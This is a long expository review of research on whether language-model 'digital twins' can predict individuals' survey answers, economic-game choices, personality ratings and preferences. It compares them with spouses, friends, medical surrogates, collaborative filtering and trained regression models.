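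Survey questions about stable matters seem easier to predict. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares people's survey answers with those of simulated versions of them, built from information collected before a cutoff date. The simulated answers were closest to the human ones on questions about family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. However, that ranking is based on the distribution of answers across the whole sample, not on individual answers.

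### How the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues group the twins' errors into five distortions. One is stereotyping, in which a twin answers like a typical member of the person's demographic group. The other four are insufficient individuation, representation bias, ideological bias and hyper-rationality.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too similar to one another and to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the model's answer without personal data and by 0.252 from the real person's answer. The news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes the twins as performing more like generic personas than like the people they represent.

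That comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because people also give different answers when asked the same question again. In Twin-2K-500, people's repeated answers were about 0.18 apart, so even an excellent twin might be as far from the person as these twins were from the generic model. This is only a rough guide, because the repeated questions were not the ones used in the comparison. The narrow spread is not necessarily a fault either, since Cronbach's formula favors cautious predictions when cues are weak.

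Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on survey questions, using 200 of their participants and Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only demographics matched the generic model's answer 75% of the time and the person's answer 61% of the time. Twins given both an interview and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. With the right information, a twin's answers can therefore differ considerably from the model's default answers.

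Representation bias means twins are more accurate for some groups than others. In the Megastudy, accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data represents some of these groups better.

Part of the difference may come from the people instead. Among Park and colleagues' participants, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups when the prompt contained only demographics, and by 2.7 points with the interview and survey answers. Retest agreement differed by 3.5 points between education groups, and the people who were hardest to predict also changed their own answers most. Moderates were among the easiest to predict in the Megastudy but the hardest for Park and colleagues' interview twins. This may be because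 of the scoring. Moderates probably choose middling answers more often, and a distance-based score penalizes errors near the middle of a scale only lightly, while exact match gives no credit for them.

Peng and colleagues use "ideological bias" to mean a consistent lean in the twins' answers, which need not be to the left or right. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers showed more belief that others are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more support for regulating hidden fees. The twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. But the twins rated ideas as less creative because they came from humans. A company that used such twins to test public reaction to a hiring algorithm would get too favorable a result.

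This lean depends on how the twin is built. Park and colleagues combined questions about whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful into a trust index from −1 to 1. Participants averaged −0.16. Twins built from survey answers were too trusting, at 0.12, while those built from interviews were not trusting enough, at −0.24. On questions related to political ideology, twins built from both surveys and interviews had almost no partisan lean.

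### Too rational, or too well read

Hyper-rationality means that twins know more and reason better than the people they represent. In the Megastudy, twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, and their answers reflected stronger intuition about numbers. They were also more likely than people to choose online content in order to influence what a platform would recommend next.

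The twins also failed to reproduce two common inconsistencies in people's choices, the attraction effect and the compromise effect. In the attraction effect, when a shop adds a third product that is clearly worse than one of the two already on offer, the better one tends to sell more, although nothing about it has changed. In the compromise effect, people tend to favor an option once it becomes the middle one of three.

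On famous experiments, twins may instead seem more like people than they are. People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected for them. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model probably learned the published result during training. A developer who tests twins only on textbook experiments could therefore mistake memorized results for human biases.

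A digital twin can mispredict a person by answering correctly when the person would get the question wrong. In the lens model's terms, this is a problem of cue utilization. If Denise's record contains several wrong answers to arithmetic problems, those are valid cues that she will get the next one wrong, and a twin that still answers correctly has given them too little weight. Models are usually trained to be more accurate about the world, which does not correct this problem.

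### Games for real money

Park and colleagues tested their twins on choices that involved real money. Participants played five roles in four standard economic games and could earn up to $10, depending partly on their choices. In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the other decides how much to return. Participants played both roles. In the public goods game, players contribute to a common pool that returns 50 cents to them for every dollar they put in. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

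All choices were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the twins' results depend heavily on which score one reads:

| Information in the prompt | Mean absolute error | Correlation across people, within each game | Profile correlation across the five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Other survey answers | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
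| Interview | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Retest | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Richer information did not reduce the error, and the small differences in error between the five prompts were not statistically significant. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and none of the twins clearly improved on that baseline.

The two correlations rank the prompts in nearly opposite orders. The profile correlation mostly reflects whether the twins predicted which games generally lead people to choose large amounts. The correlation within each game measures whether the twins identified who was more generous or cooperative than others. The interview raised the within-game correlation only from 0.04 to 0.11.

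Park and colleagues attribute the failure to hyper-rationality. For each game, they calculated the choice that would earn the player the most and measured how much closer the twins came to it than the participants did. The average difference was 0.042 for twins given demographics and 0.043 for those given an interview and survey answers, compared with 0.013 when participants played again.

The term fits these results only loosely. Most of the excess comes from one game, the public goods game, where the twins with the fullest information contributed 56% of their money and people contributed 74%. In the trust game, sending everything earned the most, because the other players returned 47% of the tripled amount on average. People sent 68% and the same twins sent 52%, so the twins were less rational than people by this standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, twins with demographics cooperated 98%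 of the time, compared with 64% for people, although defecting pays more.

A simpler explanation is that the twins stayed close to the model's default choices. With no personal data, Opus 5.5 sent half its money in the trust game, contributed half in the public goods game and always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. With interviews and survey answers, 68% to 75% of the twins cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but their choices in the other two games barely changed. If this explanation is right, the distortion in the games arises mainly because the twins differ too little from one another, and making the model less clever would not fix it.

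### Moral questions and experiments

Park and colleagues' study asked about social and moral attitudes, such as whether sex before marriage is wrong. On 30 such questions, twins given both a person's interview and survey answers matched the person 69% of the time, while people gave the same answer 79% of the time when asked again. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.40 and people's repeat answers scored 0.62. Predictions from demographics alone scored 0.16.

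These results are encouraging for general moral attitudes, but predicting a judgment about a particular case is a different task. To predict Denise's kidney ratings, a twin would need to know how much weight she gives a patient's heavy drinking against their age and children. A general attitude question can show that she disapproves of heavy drinking, but it doesn't measure that weight.

Park and colleagues also ran five experiments, one of which tested whether people judge a harm to be worse when someone caused it on purpose. People rated intentional harm as worse by 0.41 standard deviations. The difference was about twice as large (0.81) for the twins with the fullest information and about six times as large (2.52) for the twins with demographics.

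The twins typically exaggerated the effects. Across the five experiments, the median effect among the fullest twins was 4.9 times as large as among people, partly because twins in the same condition gave such similar answers. The twins were better at predicting which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are too few to make that correlation reliable.

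Such exaggeration can mislead a researcher who uses twins to plan a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting each of the four effects that clearly appeared in people, the researcher would need 21 to 145 participants per group, depending on the experiment. The interview twins' results would suggest 3 to 20. (For one experiment, in which each person saw both conditions, these figures are totals.) A study planned from the twins would probably be too small to detect the effect.

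### Why the survey results look so much better

The gain from personal data is a better way to compare the Megastudy twins with Park and colleagues' twins than accuracy alone. Park and colleagues' best twin beat the most common human answer by 13.5 percentage points, while the Megastudy twins beat a model with no personal data by 1.4. The most common human answer is also the harder baseline, because it requires real survey data. The Megastudy twins were slightly more accurate, at 74.8% against 72.8%, but random guessing also scores higher in the Megastudy. It scores 62.9% there and 35% on Park and colleagues' survey questions, where only exact matches counted.

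Peng and colleagues point to another difference in scoring. The high correlations in the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study were profile correlations, which do not show whether a twin can tell people apart. This objection was correct, but the 2026 version also reports correlations across people. These are the results for the interview twins:

| Outcome | Correlation across people | Corrected for random error | Retest correlation |
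|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with ordered answers | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Yes-or-no survey questions | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Big Five personality scores | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Economic games | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The first two rows estimate the correlation between underlying opinions rather than recorded answers, which usually gives a higher figure. But the gap between 0.57 and the Megastudy's 0.197 is probably too large for this to explain. The headline figures can't be compared because they were scored differently, but a real difference remains when the scoring is similar.

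Newer models account for only part of the difference. Park and colleagues' twins reached 68.3% with GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 used in the Megastudy, when they had both the interview and survey answers. That is 9 points better than guessing the most common answer, and switching to Opus 5.5 added about a third of the final gain over that baseline. On the games, the interview twins' error was the same with GPT-4o and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 might still do better than GPT-4.1 on the Megastudy's questions, since Peng and colleagues did not test it, but the better models they did test, up to Gemini 3 Pro, had not helped.

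Random error in people's answers could also lower the correlation, but the Megastudy asked each question only once, so it has no retest to measure that error. If its outcomes were as unstable as those of the economic games, which had a reliability of 0.44, correcting for random error with Spearman's formula would raise the twins' correlation to about 0.197 / √0.44 = 0.30. That is still less than half of the 0.66 for ordered survey questions, so random error is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower correlation.

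The strongest remaining explanation is how closely the personal data relates to the question. In Park and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5 judged that 55% of the answers to be predicted were stated or implied by the person's other survey answers, and 41% by the interview. The interview offered almost no basis for predicting how people played the games. The interview's advantage over survey answers was also largest on the questions that participants had most often answered in passing during the interview.

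The Megastudy's results fit this explanation. Its twins did better on topics that their records covered well, and the correlation of 0.555 for feeling a lack of control is about as high as Park and colleagues' results. Results from conventional statistical models also support it. Even when a model used the full records and was trained on 650 people's answers to the question being predicted, its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The records evidently contained little useful information for most of the new questions, so a better language model could not have extracted much more from them in the same way.

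The effect of the task type itself is harder to determine. Digital twins predicted answers to political questions well in Park and colleagues' study but badly in the Megastudy, so the topic alone does not determine how predictable a question is. The economic games, unlike the survey questions, require a choice about real money, and the interviews contain almost nothing about them. Either difference could explain the poor results.

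Researchers could use the Twin-2K-500 panel to find out why the earlier predictions failed, because its members' records already include answers to hypothetical or real versions of the dictator and trust games. The members could play Park and colleagues' games for money, and researchers could test whether their twins predict the results. If the twins succeeded, missing information would be the likely reason for the earlier failure. If they failed even with a record of similar choices, the problem would lie in the task or in how the model uses the information it has.

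## Comparison with friends, partners and strangers

Denise's digital twin may predict her choices badly and still do better than the people who know her. Suppose her husband, Ray, guesses how much money she would send a stranger in the trust game. He has never seen her play it, so he might do no better than her twin.

Psychologists usually measure how well people know each other by self-other agreement. They ask many people to rate themselves on a trait, ask someone who knows each person to rate that person on the same trait, and correlate the two sets of ratings.

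### Facebook Likes against friends

The best-known comparison between a computer's judgments of people and those of their friends predates modern language models. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared their Likes, the things they had endorsed on the site. Friends and relatives of some users rated them on a 10-item questionnaire. The computer's predictions from Likes correlated 0.56 with users' self-ratings, while the ratings by friends and relatives correlated 0.49.

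Youyou and colleagues used a regression to make the computer's predictions. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reuses those predictions, they divided the users into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted to the other nine (ten-fold cross-validation). The regression picked up, for example, that people who like Salvador Dalí or meditation tend to rate themselves high on openness.

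The model's predictions became more accurate as the number of Likes increased. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* reports that the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the model to outdo parents and siblings but not spouses, whose ratings correlated about 0.58 with the users' self-ratings.

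### Whether the contest was fair

The regression had an advantage because it was trained on the Likes and self-ratings of thousands of other users, while the friends had no self-ratings to learn from.

The friends also answered only ten questions, two per trait, and such a short questionnaire adds random error to their ratings. If the ratings had a reliability below about 0.77, correcting for this error with Spearman's formula would raise the friends' correlation from 0.49 to above the computer's 0.56. In Marengo and Settanni's study of Italian Facebook users, the internal consistency of a ten-item test, a rough estimate of reliability, ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. Still, the accuracy of the friends in the 2015 study was similar to the average for colleagues, friends and relatives in decades of earlier research.

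Averaging would have helped the friends too. Two friends' ratings of the same user correlated about 0.38 with each other, so much of what each friend got wrong was particular to that friend. The expected accuracy of two friends' average is:

accuracy of one friend ÷ √((1 + agreement between friends) ÷ 2) = 0.49 ÷ √0.69 ≈ 0.59

Two friends together should therefore do about as well as a spouse, and slightly better than the regression.

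Whether self-ratings are the right criterion is harder to settle. They describe how people see themselves, and people use Likes partly to show that self-image to others. Suppose Denise thinks of herself as adventurous and likes pages about mountaineering, but spends her weekends at home. The regression's prediction will match her self-rating more closely than Ray's rating does, even though Ray's may describe her behavior better.

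Youyou and colleagues addressed this by testing which ratings were more closely related to other facts about the users, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's ratings did better than the friends', and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings. But a score calculated from Likes can contain information unrelated to personality. Someone who likes a political party's page has more or less stated a political attitude, and some of that information can remain in the score for openness.

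### Language models as judges of personality

Unlike the regression, a language model can rate a person's personality from their words without any examples of how other people rated themselves. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues tested this in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), using recordings of people speaking their passing thoughts aloud and a separate set of short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models rated each speaker on the Big Five from the words alone. The models' agreement with the speakers' self-ratings matched or exceeded established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by other people. The average of the models' ratings agreed best.

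The comparison with friends is indirect, however. The University of Michigan's news release *Say what's on your mind* says the AI's ratings often matched self-ratings better than those of friends or family did, but acknowledges that the researchers did not test the AI against friends or family. The benchmark comes from other studies, in which different people were rated by different judges. The sample was also small, at just over 160 people. At that size, a true correlation of 0.50 on one trait could easily come out anywhere from 0.37 to 0.61, a range that includes the 2015 results for both friends and the regression.

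In a follow-up by the same group, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) returned to the diaries of 108 participants. Each day, participants took about a minute to describe the day's most significant event, including who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. They made about 15 recordings each, averaging 120 words. The researchers told six models to rate each entry for five kinds of psychological problem as if they were the participant, then averaged the six ratings.

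These averages correlated with participants' own daily reports at 0.42 for differences between people and 0.28 for differences between one person's better and worse days. The first figure is similar to the agreement between friends' ratings and self-ratings of personality, but the two aren't directly comparable, because psychological problems may be easier or harder to recognize than personality traits.

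### Weak results from interviews and posts

Other researchers have obtained much lower correlations. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 518 of 555 interviews that had complete personality scores. The participants included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and people recovering from injuries. Interviewers asked them mainly about their recent experiences and how they were coping. Four language models rated each person. The highest correlation with self-ratings was 0.25 for a trait and 0.27 for a single questionnaire item, and several correlations were negative.

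Some errors came from treating a passing situation as a lasting trait. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. A model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the participant rated it 2.0.

The way the researchers prepared the transcripts might have contributed, but it can't be the main explanation. They removed punctuation and very common words, and standard lists of such words include "not", so "I'm not outgoing" could have reached a model as "outgoing". *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same interviews, used the conversations in their original form, and GPT-5 mini's highest correlation was only 0.16.

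Predictions from social media posts can look more accurate than they are if researchers report only the average error. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, first with the user's posts and then without them. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two smaller models had an error of 0.47 with no information about the user.

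The errors could be low because most users resembled one another. Half of them scored 4.25 or higher on openness, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will usually be close. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users but about 1.1 points for the least open quarter, who were less typical of the sample.

The main baseline in this study is also easy to beat. For each user, Di Cursi and colleagues drew a random score from the general population's distribution. If scores follow a bell curve, random draws have an average error about 41% larger than predicting the population average for everyone, because drawing at random adds variation. Beating random draws is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about the user. The researchers reach a similar conclusion from the predictions made without posts. Their models are old by the standards of late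 2026, and the researchers expect that newer ones may do better.

As a check, they also gave the models each user's true trait scores in place of the posts. Most of the models still did not answer the questionnaire consistently with those scores, though GPT-4 did so convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism. The weaker models therefore had difficulty both finding personality in the posts and using trait information, which Funder calls utilization.

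### Why the results differ

People seem to reveal more when a model can ask them questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model held a guided conversation with each participant, and its ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with scores on a 50-item questionnaire. The next table lists these correlations alongside the others for self-rated Big Five traits.

| Judge | Information | Correlation with self-ratings |
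|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Shared life | about 0.58 |
| Friend | Acquaintance | 0.49 |
| Trained regression | Facebook Likes | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Park and colleagues) | Two-hour life interview | 0.56 |
| Chatbot | Guided conversation | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Four smaller or older models | Short interview about recent experiences | at most 0.25 |

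The two interview studies are very different. Park and colleagues' interview covered a person's whole life, whereas Zhu and colleagues' participants answered three to five prompts, for up to three minutes each. People asked about yesterday's activities or a frightening incident at work mainly describe what happened. The studies also used different models, and Opus 5.5 is far more capable than GPT-5 mini.

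Diaries are short too, but they cover many days. One entry might describe a party and the next a quiet evening, and their average is a better guide to the person than either entry alone. Ringwald and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.70 for the models' diary ratings. If this refers to averages over the whole diary period, the standard formula for combining measurements gives a reliability of only about 0.13 for a single entry. Averaging over several models also reduces error, because models differ in how they rate the same text.

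Measurement error in the self-ratings explains a small part of the weak correlations. Zhu and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire whose internal consistency ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Correcting the best correlation for this error would raise it only from 0.25 to about 0.30.

Training can make a much larger difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that agreement with self-ratings was lowest for models without task-specific training and rose as researchers adapted the model more closely to the task. In the 2026 interview study, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its predictions correlated 0.72 with conscientiousness and 0.63 with agreeableness, both higher than the spouses' average in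 2015, but −0.14 with openness.

These high figures may not reflect knowledge of individuals. The participants came from five separate studies with different questions, so a model could tell from a transcript which study its speaker belonged to. If firefighters and students differed in their average scores, the model could do well by telling firefighters from students. Two details make this plausible. A simpler regression, based on numerical summaries of the transcripts, did no better after training on 414 people than on 82, which might mean it was learning only coarse differences, although Zhu and colleagues point out that they had not tuned its settings. The average self-rating for agreeableness was also oddly low, at 2.63 out of 5, compared with a median of 3.75 among Di Cursi and colleagues' Facebook users, so scores from the five studies may not have been fully comparable. Calculating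 correlations within each of the five groups would show how much the model had learned about individuals.

### Strangers, and agreement without accuracy

A language model that reads someone's posts is in the position of a stranger. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* reviews studies in which strangers judged people's personalities with some accuracy from essays, Facebook profiles, music preferences and photographs of bedrooms or even shoes. The review distinguishes accuracy from consensus, which is agreement among the judges, who may all wrongly think, for example, that the owner of a tidy office is kind.

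Language models agree strongly with each other when they rate people from the same posts. Marengo and Settanni found that GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of extraversion correlated 0.83 with each other when averaged over two years of posts, but only 0.27 with what the users said about themselves. Agreement between models is weak evidence that their ratings are accurate, so a developer can't validate one model's ratings by checking them against another's.

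Models also agree with human strangers about famous people. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with the average ratings of 600 people and found correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. These correlations are much higher than any found for private individuals, but the task was to reproduce a public image, which the model could have learned from articles about the person. Most private individuals have no such articles written about them.

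### From personality to preferences

Knowing someone's personality well does not mean knowing what they would choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed people, who then filled in personality questionnaires and answered 25 dilemma questions. A second model tried to predict both sets of answers from the transcript. The paper's conclusion is its subtitle, "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies." A conversation about someone's life seldom reveals how they weigh the features of a dilemma.

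Partners have the same difficulty. Even after years together, they may never have discussed most of the things a researcher could ask about. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, had people predict either their partner's or a stranger's opinions of products and gave them feedback on the other person's actual opinions as they went. Knowing the person could make predictions worse, because participants who predicted a stranger learned from the feedback, while those who predicted their partner tended to rely on what they already believed. In lens model terms, the partners had better cues but gave too much weight to the wrong ones.

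More years together don't necessarily make partners better at predicting each other's tastes. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2011) compared 38 young couples with 20 couples in their sixties and seventies, most of whom had been together for decades. The older partners were less accurate at predicting each other's tastes in food, films and kitchen designs. The result is tentative because the study included so few couples, and age may have affected the predictions independently of relationship length.

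### Projection

People who don't know what someone else wants often start from what they want themselves, which psychologists call projection. A person's own taste is a cue like any other, despite projection's bad reputation. How valid it is depends on how similar the two people are and what else the predictor knows.

Dawes (1989), in *Statistical criteria for establishing a truly false consensus effect*, pointed out that one's own answer is a sample of one from the population. Suppose Ray knows that answers on a five-point scale average 3 across all kinds of questions, but has no idea how people answer this one. His best prediction of someone else's answer is:

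prediction = 3 + w × (his own answer − 3)

w = (variance between items + similarity × variance between people) ÷ (variance between items + variance between people)

Similarity is the correlation between Ray's deviations from the item means and the other person's. Variance between items is how much the item means differ, and variance between people is how much individuals differ around each item mean. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5 for a stranger whose similarity to Ray is zero. Ray should still project, because his own answer is some evidence of what people in general think. If his similarity to Denise is 0.3, w rises to 0.65, and he should predict 4.3 for her when his own answer is 5.

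Now suppose Ray learns the item mean, which is 3.2. He can no longer learn anything about people in general from his own answer, so it helps him predict Denise's only to the extent that the two of them are similar. He should start at 3.2 and add 0.3 of his own deviation of 1.8, which gives about 3.7. For a stranger, he should ignore his own answer and predict 3.2. Projection therefore helps most when the predictor knows little about the norm or closely resembles the target person, and it makes predictions worse when people rely on it more than those conditions justify.

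When people predict someone else's views, they can rely too little or too much on their own. In *Perceived consensus and predictive accuracy*, Hoch (1987) found that many people would have predicted others' opinions better if they had relied more on their own. The evidence on medical decisions suggests that people rely too much on their own preferences. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) found that people's predictions of a patient's wishes were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the patient wanted.

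Language models make a similar error, though they have no tastes of their own. Peng and colleagues' digital twins gave answers close to those the same model gave without personal data. Ray's answers help predict Denise's to the extent that the two are alike, but a model's default answer contains no information about what sets Denise apart and is useful only to the extent that it is close to the average human answer.

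### Relatives predicting treatment choices

Projection matters most when a patient can't speak. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates with hypothetical cases. They might ask Denise whether she would want to be resuscitated after a severe stroke, ask Ray separately what she would say, and count how often his answers match hers.

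*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

Like a digital twin's accuracy, the 68% should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and with how often patients give the same answer when asked again later. It still shows that families are often wrong about a yes-or-no choice between life and death, where random guessing would be right half the time.

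*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) reports a randomized trial with 401 patients over 65 and their chosen surrogates. Some surrogates read a document stating the patient's wishes, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither the document nor the discussion made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate, although discussion made some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

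The trial resembles the experiments in which language models identified a relevant fact and then did not use it. The surrogates had information about the patient's wishes in front of them, so a lack of information is unlikely to explain their errors. They may have misread general statements or relied on what they would want for themselves. A language model would not project a surrogate's fear of dying onto the patient, but it could still substitute its default answer for the patient's.

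### Which jokes someone finds funny

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a computer with people who were predicting the preferences of someone they knew. The study used jokes because humor seems to favor human judges, who understand jokes and laugh with their friends and partners. Each participant saw another person's ratings of four jokes and then predicted that person's ratings of eight others. The computer had the same four ratings, plus a large set of other people's ratings of the same jokes.

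The computer ordered the jokes correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for people and 50% for guessing. It was more accurate than strangers, friends and relatives of the target person. Participants still preferred to rely on people, partly because they found it easier to understand how a person would choose a joke.

Both accuracies are low, and what a person finds funny probably varies from one occasion to the next, which limits any predictor. The program relied on patterns in other people's ratings, such as a tendency for people who enjoy one joke to enjoy another, and had no understanding of the jokes. The friends didn't have those ratings, so the program and the friends were predicting from different information. A language model given only the four ratings and the text of the jokes would be closer to the friends' position, but we can't infer its accuracy from this study.

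### What a direct contest would require

None of the language model studies from 2025 and 2026 described so far had friends, partners or surrogates predict the same people's answers to the same items. Published accuracy figures of 68% on treatment choices and 73% on survey questions do not show that a digital twin predicts better than a spouse, because the questions differ.

A direct comparison would start with couples. One partner would answer a set of questions twice, a few weeks apart. The other partner and a digital twin (an AI model of the first partner) would each predict the answers from the first round without seeing them. Both would use the same response scale and answer the same number of questions, so that neither could make finer-grained predictions. The questions should include treatment choices and purchases as well as political opinions, because digital twins predict opinions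 best, and a test limited to opinions would favor the twin.

Ray should also give his own answers. Researchers could then calculate how much of his accuracy comes from projection and how much from knowing where Denise differs from him. They could also test whether the twin predicts Denise's answers better than Ray's own answers do. No twin study described here has used that baseline.

Choosing what information to give the twin is harder. A two-hour interview gives it, in a different form, information that Ray collected over thirty years, so the contest measures the whole system, including the interview. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to add a twin to the family's judgment. To find out whether the model reasons better than Ray, researchers would have to give both the same transcript about a stranger. The twin could easily do better than Ray in one of these designs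 and worse in the other.

The comparison should report the item-mean baseline and the within-item correlation for both judges, because Ray may know how Denise differs from other people but misjudge how people in general would answer. It should also break down results by age and sex. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* reports that the models' errors on several traits were smaller for women and younger users. Most patients who need surrogates, however, are old.

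The contest should also test Ray and the twin together. If their errors are largely unrelated, the average of their predictions could be more accurate than either prediction alone, just as two friends' ratings would have been more accurate than one friend's. Ray could also see the twin's prediction first and decide whether to change it. Partners ignored feedback about each other's taste in products, so he might well keep his own answer when the twin was right.

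## Comparison with models trained on other people's answers

Neither Ray nor Denise's digital twin has seen how other people answered the question they are predicting. A predictor trained on those answers can learn the item mean, which a twin has to estimate without them. It can also learn which cues matter for that question, and in which direction. In the lens model's terms, training fits cue utilization to cue validity, whereas a prompted language model relies on whatever cue weights it picked up from its general training.

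### Regression and decision trees

A regression turns each fact in a person's record into a number and gives it a weight:

predicted answer = item mean + w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + …

A record may contain hundreds of answers. With only a few hundred people to learn from, an ordinary regression would mistake coincidences for patterns. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

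sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero and each prediction closer to the item mean. Researchers usually pick the λ that predicts best for people they left out of the fitting.

A decision tree splits people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they trust banks and then, among those who don't, whether they rent their home. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence and fits each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations of cues that a weighted sum misses.

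### Collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering uses only ratings and needs no description of the person. The joke recommender that did better than friends and partners used the same kind of data. Suppose Denise has rated three city proposals from 0 to 10 but hasn't rated a fourth, a new bus line. The item means below come from all the town's residents, not just the four people in the table.

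| | Library | Bike lanes | Parking garage | Bus line | Similarity to Denise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Denise | 8 | 6 | 2 | ? | |
| Walt | 7 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Rosa | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | −1.00 |
| Omar | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.19 |

The program starts by subtracting the item means, which leaves Denise with deviations of +2, +1 and −3. It then compares her deviations with everyone else's by cosine similarity. Finally, it averages the others' deviations on the bus line (+3, −2 and −1), weighted by similarity, and adds the result to the item mean:

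5 + (0.98 × 3 + (−1.00) × (−2) + 0.19 × (−1)) ÷ (0.98 + 1.00 + 0.19) ≈ 7.2

Rosa's tastes are the opposite of Denise's, so Rosa's low rating is evidence that Denise will like the bus line. Omar's rating hardly matters. Three shared ratings are too few to measure similarity reliably, so real systems use many more.

Another version replaces the neighbors with a few learned dimensions. Each person and each item gets a number on every dimension. To predict the deviation, the model multiplies the person's number by the item's number on each dimension and adds the results. One dimension might turn out to resemble support for public spending, although nobody specified it in advance. Neither version works if no one has rated the bus line yet, because both rely on existing ratings of it.

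### Fine-tuning a language model

To fine-tune a language model, researchers build a prompt from one participant's record and a question, and adjust the model's parameters slightly to make the participant's real answer more probable. They repeat this for everyone in the training group and test the model on other people. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B this way by training a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.43% of the model. Unlike a regression, a fine-tuned model processes the wording of the question, so it can at least produce an answer to a new question.

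### Direct comparisons

Park and colleagues also trained a separate gradient-boosted tree model for each of their 150 survey questions. They trained each model on about 840 people's answers to that question and tested it on other participants.

| Predictor | Information about the person | Learned from others' answers to the item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | None | Yes | 59.3% |
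| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% |
| Prompted Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | No | 69.0% |
| Prompted Claude Opus 5.5 | Survey answers | No | 69.3% |
| Decision trees | Survey answers and demographics | Yes | 72.6% |
| Prompted Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |

With survey answers as the main input, the trees beat the prompted model by 3.3 points. Adding the interview let the prompted model match the trees, so the interview made up for the model's lack of other people's answers.

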